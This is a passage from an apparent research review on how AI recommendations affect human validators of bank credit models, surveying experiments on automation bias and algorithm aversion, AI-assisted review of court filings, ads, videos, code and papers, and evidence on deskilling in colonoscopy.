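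The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they often ignored it, they earned no more than the professionals who had no AI.

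But the advice changed whom they chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. A validator who often disagrees with a tool may therefore still be influenced by its errors.

The EU Policy Lab, part of the Joint Research Centre, has summarised the experiment in two ways. In *Fair decision making* (2024), it wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it stressed that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not its designers had made it fair. Both summaries are accurate, but the first might lead readers to worry about under-reliance and the second about automation bias.

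Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair model to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. However, the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices equally with and without AI. The experiment therefore suggests that AI advice failed to remove people's biases, but gives no sign that it strengthened them.

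In interviews with 13 volunteers from the experiment, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether its advice had been right.

The participants in this experiment are the closest to banking, but their task was very different from validation. The professionals compared short profiles and could not examine the AI or request more evidence, and the researchers did not plant wrong recommendations for them to find. The experiment is good evidence that warning professionals about a known bias in an AI may not make them rely on the AI less, but it does not estimate how many flaws validators would miss.

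### Aversion, appreciation and the average result

Many studies have examined algorithm aversion. According to Beck and colleagues, a well-known 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than people overall. Logg, Minson and Moore used the term "algorithm appreciation" in 2019 for the opposite tendency, a preference for advice from algorithms over advice from other people. Participants in a 2003 experiment included in Goddard's review were also initially inclined to trust an automated aid more than a human one.

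These results may be compatible, because people can trust a machine at first and lose that trust when they see it fail. If so, their trust depends largely on which errors they see. A validator will quickly notice when a tool raises a silly finding against a sound scorecard, but may never notice that it missed a study. The validator might then learn to dismiss the tool's warnings while still trusting its approvals.

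Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

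The worked example of a bank with 100 flawed models can show the same pattern. If the validators reject a few of the AI's correct flags and find no flaws that it missed, the bank is better off than with validators alone but worse off than if it had accepted every AI verdict.

The combination of person and AI did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. In classifying bird images, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

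Within one review, the tool is probably better at running 40 inputs through the scorecard and comparing the results with the specification, while the validator may be better at seeing that the district study lacks a breakdown by group. An approval recommendation combines these tasks into one verdict, so the validator has to decide how much to trust it as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues think people and AI might do better if each handled only the parts they are best at, but just three of the experiments divided the work in advance. The average result in those three was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

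The type of task also mattered. The shortfall was 0.27 when participants chose between fixed options, such as approve or reject. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination had an advantage of 0.19, although that figure could be due to chance. If the difference carries over to model validation, help with drafting a validation report may be safer than a proposed verdict. But a drafted report can also imply a verdict, and the experiments on creation did not examine this.

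Participants' expertise made no significant difference, and neither did showing them explanations or the AI's confidence. This gives some reason to doubt that well-written explanations will make validators better at judging a recommendation. But the results varied enormously between experiments, and the researchers could only partly explain why, so an average is weak evidence about any particular workplace. Many kinds of AI have improved a great deal since June 2023, so there are probably now more validation tasks on which the AI does better alone.

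The pooled figures also mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. An experiment could show a large gain over people working alone even if its participants missed every error the AI made. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence about how many flaws a bank would catch in total, but not about whether its validators would still challenge the AI's recommendations.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

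Some recent experiments have tested how wrong advice affects trained professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

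Experience helped a great deal, but the experts still lost more than a third of their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong. It is unclear how much of that loss came from wrong suggestions displacing their own judgement, because correct suggestions had presumably raised their accuracy above what it would have been unaided. If the experts would have scored 70% unaided, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 points, not 37.

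The same difficulty affects the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ordinary medical sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

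Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. Participants were also free to ignore the AI, and about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average may understate the effect on those who did.

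The trial is still largely relevant to newer models, which make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o, because the researchers inserted the errors. It tested how people respond to a fluent recommendation that is wrong, and newer models write at least as fluently. The physicians had to weigh evidence and propose next steps, so their task was fairly similar to that of a validator who receives a well-argued approval. The trial also shows that training does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. But it had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of good advice. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians in 2026.

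### Short tasks, frequent errors and low stakes

The experiments differ in who took part and what the researchers compared, but in most of them the advice was wrong much more often than a bank would tolerate.

| Experiment | Participants | How often the advice failed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 80 students | 12% of events | No aid |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 57% of scored suggestions | Other working conditions |
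| Gaudeul and colleagues | 1,411 professionals | No planted errors | No AI |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 30% of later suggestions | Correct suggestions |
| ChatGPT-4o trial | 44 physicians | 50% of cases in one group | Error-free suggestions |

Researchers make the aid err often because they could not otherwise observe enough errors, so the number of bad decisions in an experiment doesn't indicate how many a bank would make. The share of the aid's errors that people miss might be a better guide, but it could well be higher in a bank. Goddard's review includes studies in which people performed better with a less reliable aid because they stayed alert. Validators whose tool is wrong in one of every 20 approvals have less to keep them alert than radiologists whose tool is wrong almost one time in three.

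Validators may have weeks to review a model, while Beck's participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the scored tables and the physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. The extra time should help validators, but how much is uncertain. Among Beck's participants, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, slower participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones.

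Expertise should help too, though the radiologists and physicians show that it may not help enough. The effect of career consequences is harder to guess. A validator's name is on the report, and a serious mistake could damage their reputation, which gives them a reason to check that an online worker does not have. But validators, unlike participants in an experiment, can upset people by disagreeing with the machine. A trader may email to hurry them along, as happened to JPMorgan's reviewers, and developers may dispute their findings. These pressures could easily outweigh a validator's fear of being blamed years later.

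The experiments were also too short to show whether people lose skill or learn a tool's weaknesses over months of use. In nearly all of them, participants already had the evidence they needed to catch an error. The physicians could look things up, but they could not examine a patient. Validators have to decide which tests to run and which documents to request, and a recommendation to approve may influence those decisions before they have any evidence to interpret. None of these experiments measured that effect.

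## Studies of AI-assisted review of submitted work

Validators look for faults in a file that somebody else has prepared and wants approved. Most experiments on machine advice gave people a simpler task, such as accepting or rejecting a single figure. In a smaller group of studies that comes closer to validation, people used AI to check court filings, advertisements, teaching videos and research papers. None of these people validated bank models, but most could compare the AI's output with the original material.

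### Verdicts with quotations from the file

The most favourable result comes from debt collection. If a defendant does not respond to a debt collection lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the filing meets the legal requirements. Defendants respond to only 6% of these lawsuits at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, so usually nobody else points out errors in the filing. The staff spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented it.

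They then built an AI tool to assess whether a filing meets each requirement. The tool retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and checks that each one appears in the filing. It then writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation. Reviewers can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Those with the tool judged 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They were also about a quarter faster on average, and 34% faster at checking the date of the last payment.

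Most of the gain came from fewer unfounded objections. Each group's cases contained 89 defects in total. Based on the published rates, students missed about 22 of these without the tool and about 14 with it. They wrongly rejected roughly 140 sound requirements without the tool and roughly 75 with it. Six of the eight extra defects caught with the tool concerned one requirement, that the company must not ask for more than it had claimed in its complaint. For a bank, this would mean many fewer mistaken findings and a modest improvement in catching flawed models.

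Several features of the task probably helped. A filing runs to about 55 pages, and finding a date in it takes much longer than confirming the date once someone has pointed to the page. Reviewers saved the most time, 30% or more, on the four requirements that involved this kind of search. On the chain of title, where they had to work out who had owned the debt and when, they saved 18%, which could be due to chance.

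The tool also divided each case into small claims, so a student could reject one without disputing the rest, and it gave no overall verdict to defer to. But every student with the tool received both recommendations and quotations, so the trial can't show how much the quotations contributed or whether the recommendations added anything to them.

A validation tool could likewise show the scorecard's specified weight of −0.4 beside the deployed weight of +0.7, and a validator could confirm the mismatch in seconds. Quotations are less useful when the developers have left something out. The legal requirements did cover some missing evidence, because a filing can fail on the chain of title if nothing proves that one company sold the debt to another. Students caught three of six such defects with the tool and three of six without it. These are too few cases to settle whether the tool helps people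 notice gaps, but they give no sign that it does.

The tool's recommendations were wrong about 7% of the time, which is closer to the 4.8% of wrong approvals in the worked example than to the error rates in most of the earlier experiments. The errors were the tool's own, not planted. Students with the tool corrected most of its mistakes, but students without it were right slightly more often on the same items, so the tool caused some over-reliance. A bank would need this kind of matched comparison, although this one combines missed defects with false alarms.

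The students were new to the task and used the tool for only one session. They were also much stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to prevent a judgment. Court staff had less than half as much time as the students and no checklist of the kind the students used. A validator with a long queue may be more like the court staff than the students. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should show whether the gains last.

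### Machine-made objections

Validators can overlook a flaw when a machine recommends approval, but they can also let a machine-generated list of flaws replace their own judgement. One example comes from Anoki, which generates 15-second video advertisements from online product pages. The scenes often get details wrong, such as adding a pocket to trousers. Anoki therefore uses other AI models, which it calls judges, to compare each scene with the product's catalogue photos. The judges flag possible faults and cite the evidence, but do not decide whether the company can use the advertisement.

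In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), five of the company's reviewers checked 120 advertisements with these findings on screen. They had to accept or reject each finding and could add their own. Two reviewers later checked 60 of the same advertisements with the findings hidden. These two marked the product as wrong in 26% of scenes on average, whereas a majority of the first-round reviewers had done so in 58%.

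One of the two reviewers had already reviewed all 60 scenes two weeks earlier with the findings on screen. This reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. The difference is large, but it comes from one person, who saw the findings first and may have been quicker and less careful the second time.

The difference also doesn't show which set of answers was better. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of its 56 flags (46%) were right. This gap doesn't establish that the reviewers accepted many false findings, because the main round may have had a higher share of faulty scenes, which would make more of the judge's flags right. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in that round, compared with 47% of the labelled ones.

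Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the reviewers' acceptance of the judge's flags was over-trust. Nobody labelled the main round independently, so the share of faulty scenes is unknown. If the judge made errors at the same rates on both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the main round were faulty and about 84% of its flags were right, so reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags were, if anything, too sceptical. If only 26% of scenes were faulty, as the two reviewers without the findings thought, at most 37% of the flags could have been right, and reviewers accepted far too many.

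Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about pronunciation. A reviewer can settle whether a narrator mispronounced a word by listening to the line again. Whether the colour of a generated watch strap is too far from the photo is a matter of degree, and a flag could easily sway the reviewer's judgment. In model validation, a reviewer can similarly check whether the deployed scorecard has the wrong weight, but whether the developers' documentation is inadequate is more a matter of degree.

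The findings may also have kept reviewers from marking fewer errors as they went on. Without them, the reviewer who had seen both versions marked 25% of scenes as wrong in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while the typical review shrank from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the same reviewer marked 61% in the first 20 and 59% in the last 20. The findings may have sustained the reviewer's attention, or clicking on them may have required less of it. The other reviewer's marks did not decline.

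These reviewers worked on short advertisements and could reject a false finding with one click. In a bank, mistaken findings would take more work to reject, and they could make approval almost meaningless. Anoki rejects a whole advertisement if one scene has a wrong product, and based on the reviewers' marks, 117 of the 120 would have failed under this rule alone.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes how the organisers of one initiative to reproduce conference papers withdrew a claim that a paper's result was incorrect, because they found that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Developers have good reason to look for mistakes of this kind in a validator's findings, but no reason to dispute a mistaken approval. A court is in a similar position when a defendant never responds, because nobody objects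 if it wrongly accepts a filing.

### Doubting a score without acting on the doubt

A recommendation on a whole model involves some judgement that quotations can't settle. EduPanel, an AI system for evaluating teaching videos, is a closer comparison. It rates each video from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and suitability for a particular learner, and gives its reasons. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 videos on ten qualities without AI. The raters then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own ratings.

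The researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They kept 26 of these planted errors, each of which a rater could verify from the video alone. They warned the raters that the assistant could be wrong but did not tell them that any scores had been altered. Raters disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with sound AI scores 10% of the time. They disagreed with four-point errors 55% of the time but with two-point errors only 29% of the time.

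The other 56% were not all cases of deference, because a rater who chose the neutral middle of the agreement scale did not count as having caught the error. But the raters had already scored every video themselves, so they could spot many errors by comparing the AI's score with their own. A validator who saw the recommendation first would have no score of their own to compare, and might catch fewer errors.

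Nine of the planted errors were excessive praise for a video, which is the closest match to wrongly recommending approval. Raters caught these 51% of the time. This figure is not an estimate of how often bank validators would still catch wrong approval recommendations, because it rests on nine items and experts often disagree about teaching quality even without AI.

The raters' revisions to their own ratings may matter more for validation than their stated agreement with the AI. When stating agreement, they distinguished sound AI scores from flawed ones fairly well, but they hardly did so when deciding whether to revise. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was sound. A validator could similarly doubt a recommendation without turning the doubt into a finding, as JPMorgan's reviewers did when they called the spreadsheets error-prone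 and approved the model anyway. The comparison is loose, because a rater who keeps a sound rating after seeing a bad AI score has done nothing wrong.

The AI was useful too. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but EduPanel flagged the error. On scores the researchers had not altered, the average error in people's ratings fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's output. However, the researcher who set the correct scores had also read the AI's comments. Against standards based only on the human ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look.

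### Errors in other people's code

Checking published research is probably the task most like validation, because it involves rerunning someone else's code on their data. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that worked without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or mainly by directing ChatGPT. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a social science paper, find errors in its code and propose further tests of its conclusions. The organisers chose papers they already knew contained coding errors.

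Brodeur and colleagues found that teams reproduced research results at similar rates without AI (94%) and with an AI assistant (91%). But the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. The working-paper version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reports a gap of 0.7 errors per team. The study found no measurable advantage from the assistant on any outcome.

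These teams could ask ChatGPT anything or ignore it, and it did not give them an approval recommendation, so the result is evidence about the effect of a general assistant, not about deference to a verdict. Teams may have spent time on the chatbot instead of reading the code, or they may have looked less closely at code it had summarised. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the researchers compared the teams on several outcomes and most showed no difference.

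The experiment ran from February to November 2024, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Teams that mainly directed the AI reproduced only 37% of results, but that figure is now out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* had appeared by June 2026. An assistant that finds more errors by itself would probably increase the number of errors teams report, even if people read the code less carefully.

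For bank validators, this is the most worrying result. The participants were researchers with relevant training, the work took most of a day, and the assistant could write and explain code. Those who used the assistant reproduced the numbers about as well as those who didn't, but found fewer serious faults. A validator could likewise rebuild the scorecard and miss that a borrower at exactly 80% utilisation falls into the wrong bin.

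### AI in scientific peer review

Peer reviewers also judge submitted work, usually without rerunning it. In the largest trial of AI assistance for peer reviewers, the AI commented on their reviews instead of on the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. An AI system could post private comments on each selected review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. The comments covered vague criticisms that needed to be more specific, passages that might answer the reviewer's questions, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system not to suggest new criticisms, and it gave no verdict on the paper.

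Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative. This kind of help leaves little room for automation bias about the paper itself, because reviewers have already formed an opinion and the AI does not offer a competing one.

A validation tool could do the same with a draft finding. If a validator had written that calibration "looks weak in places", the tool could prompt the validator to specify the segment and the predicted and actual numbers of defaults. Those details would make the finding harder for developers to dismiss. But the trial did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors in the papers, and a system that only improves existing criticisms cannot help with a flaw the reviewer never noticed.

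AI systems can also write their own criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. They tended to consider the correct AI criticisms more important than the human ones.

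A validator who received findings from a tool like this would have good reason to read and check them. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and most of these were correct. But if 86% of findings are correct and errors are independent, a list of five contains at least one wrong finding about half the time. Newer models probably do better, but validators would still have to find out which findings were wrong.

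The study also suggests that AI may be better at showing people where to look than at telling them what is wrong. Together, the three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the same specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers raised the same criticism in 21% of the pairs compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%. A bank should therefore not treat a finding as confirmed just because a second AI tool reports it too.

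How many errors an AI reviewer misses depends heavily on the model and the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested twelve AI systems on them. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. One system that could run its own code found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 27% of the errors in how those papers described other work.

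These two studies provide evidence about how many flaws a tool might flag and how often it might be wrong. They do not provide evidence about what validators would do with its output, because neither study gave human reviewers the AI's criticisms before they decided.

### The closest match to a validation desk

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any single feature, but the results seem to depend on what the AI supplied and how easily people could check it.

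| Study | What the AI supplied | How easily people could check it | Reviewers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | A verdict on each requirement, with quotations | Usually in seconds | Law students new to the task | More accurate and faster |
| Agarwaal and colleagues | Flags with evidence | Easily for pronunciation, less so for appearance | Company reviewers | Many more faults marked, an unknown share of them real |
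| Dong and colleagues | A score with reasons | By watching the video, with some matters of taste | People with teaching experience | 44% of planted errors caught, few ratings revised |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Answers to whatever teams asked | Slowly, by working through code and data | Researchers | Fewer major errors found |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Comments on the reviewer's own review | By rereading the review and the paper | Peer reviewers | More reviews revised and made clearer |

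Expertise does not explain the pattern. Law students who had just learned the task showed the clearest gain, while trained researchers found fewer major errors with an assistant than without one. This doesn't mean that novices use AI better, because the students were confirming facts on a page while the researchers were searching code for mistakes that nobody had pointed out. Expertise probably helps most when a reviewer must decide what a file should contain, which the court trial hardly tested.

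Bank model validators are specialists, as in Brodeur's experiment, and they can rerun the model and request more evidence. The recommendation they receive is an overall judgement with reasons, so it resembles EduPanel's scores more than the court tool's verdicts on single requirements. Some of the reasons are as easy to check as a date in a court filing, but a claim that the scorecard suits its purpose is harder to verify.

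The court trial is a reasonable guide to the parts of a recommendation that a validator can confirm in seconds, which include the deployed weights, the default counts in segment B and most of the replication. It suggests that AI would help with these. The research-checking experiment used old AI models, but it is the better guide to flaws that the tool has not mentioned, such as the missing district breakdown, because its participants also had to search for problems themselves. If both results apply to validators, AI would improve their performance overall but worsen it on flaws the tool leaves out, as happened with Skitka's students.

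That prediction combines results from different tasks, and no study in this group tested it directly or put reviewers under the kind of pressure that JPMorgan's validators faced.

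## Evidence from professionals who work with machine advice every day

Short experiments cannot show whether people gradually learn a tool's weaknesses or lose their own skills. Studies of lenders, child-welfare workers and doctors give some evidence on both. These studies are harder to interpret than experiments because other things changed at the same time, and none covers bank validators. But they examine people making real decisions in their own jobs, in some cases over several years.

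### When lenders' overrides add information

Many lenders use a credit model but let their staff depart from it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested whether this discretion helps. They studied 428 suppliers that sold goods to other businesses on credit and used a model from the company Credit2B, which recommended a credit limit for each customer. The researchers randomly gave about half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit if they had private information about the customer. The others still saw a fixed recommendation.

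Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. Over the next two months, payment defaults in their portfolios also fell by 13% more. A "default" here could be a payment only a few days late, which is milder than the defaults a bank's scorecard predicts. The suppliers' total lending did not change detectably, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores, so they had not simply turned away risky customers. They therefore probably knew something useful that was not in the model's data.

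The improvement came mostly from private customers with no social media accounts, about which little public information was available. For public companies and private firms that used social media, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider had worse payment results. They may have accepted more risk to win sales, since their orders grew much more than those of suppliers without the slider.

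Other lending studies also suggest that overrides help when people have information the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a small-business lender in China that let AI alone make its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then had loan officers decide with the AI's recommendations in front of them. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to record as data, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

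People can also do worse than a machine on difficult cases. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. A model's complexity is therefore not enough reason to expect a validator to improve on a machine's recommendation. The validator also needs relevant information that the machine lacks and an incentive to use it well.

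Permission to disagree with AI recommendations may not be enough. In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University described a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate those recommendations critically.

### Child-welfare screeners and miscalculated scores

The strongest field evidence that people do not simply defer to machines comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool uses county records to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. Staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the cases the tool rates most dangerous.

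Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that it had sometimes displayed the wrong score by accident, because some database queries had returned zeros instead of the true values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones. They found that staff making real decisions about children were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

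In this study, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not the child was at risk. Most of the errors were small. Staff could also have seemed to correct the tool without noticing its errors, because someone who ignored the score and judged each case from the call and the records would agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff's decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the staff did not ignore it completely. But they may have ignored it in many cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. It may not matter much to a bank which explanation is right,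 because a validator who reaches a separate judgement can protect the bank from a tool's error without realising that the tool made one.

The hotline staff had a good basis for a separate judgement because they had information from the call, while the tool used only administrative records. They could also read those records, so they might have seen a family's history where the tool had counted zero. A validator often starts with the same file as the tool, including the developers' notes, and has to examine the data, run a test or question the developers to learn anything different.

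The type of task may also have helped the hotline staff. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in predictions about people's behaviour. Screening calls involves predicting what will happen to a child, whereas finding a wrong weight in a deployed scorecard is a diagnostic task, so validators may defer to a machine more readily than the hotline staff did.

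People may also correct errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Validators under pressure to approve a model might similarly question a mistaken rejection more closely than a mistaken approval.

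### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Using a tool every day could weaken the skills people need to disagree with it. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived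 with those from the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might have left doctors tired or short of time.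 Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

The patients may also have changed in ways that the adjustment missed. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, so it drops if fewer patients have one. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found earlier without it. They may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, but a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

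The fall was also uneven. Based on the published figures, the five women among the 19 doctors accounted for about two-thirds of it. They had started with a much higher detection rate than the men, and the two centres with the highest initial rates also declined most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at those centres could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports this as an objection to the idea that the doctors lost skill, although a modest loss of skill might affect only the detection of less obvious growths.

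In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less and turn to other work because a tool does the task reliably. They argue that skill reallocation is harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, faulty or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for better trials.

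### Later results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards.

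The trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, because its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once people stop using AI. Validators who use a tool every week would be more like the Polish doctors.

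*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Doctors' adenoma detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who had started with high rates continued to improve. However, three years of practice could have hidden some loss of skill, and the researchers did not randomly assign patients to rooms.

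In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East suggest, based on the Japanese data, that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. In groups of equal size, doctors without AI found 31 invasive cancers and doctors with AI found 16. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these numbers were small and probably reflected unmeasured differences between patients. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. Still, a validation tool that raised many minor findings could plausibly distract a validator from looking for a major one.

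Radiotherapy planning is closer to validation because the staff produce technical work and check its quality. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), planners who used an AI system reported losing skill at planning by hand and at checking quality. Some also began to defer to the AI even when their experience suggested otherwise. The evidence is limited to participants' accounts and an informal exercise in which a couple of planners worked without the AI.

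The medical evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak. It gives banks a reason to test whether their validators can still find flaws unaided, but it doesn't show how much skill those validators might lose.

### How validators could lose the ability to disagree

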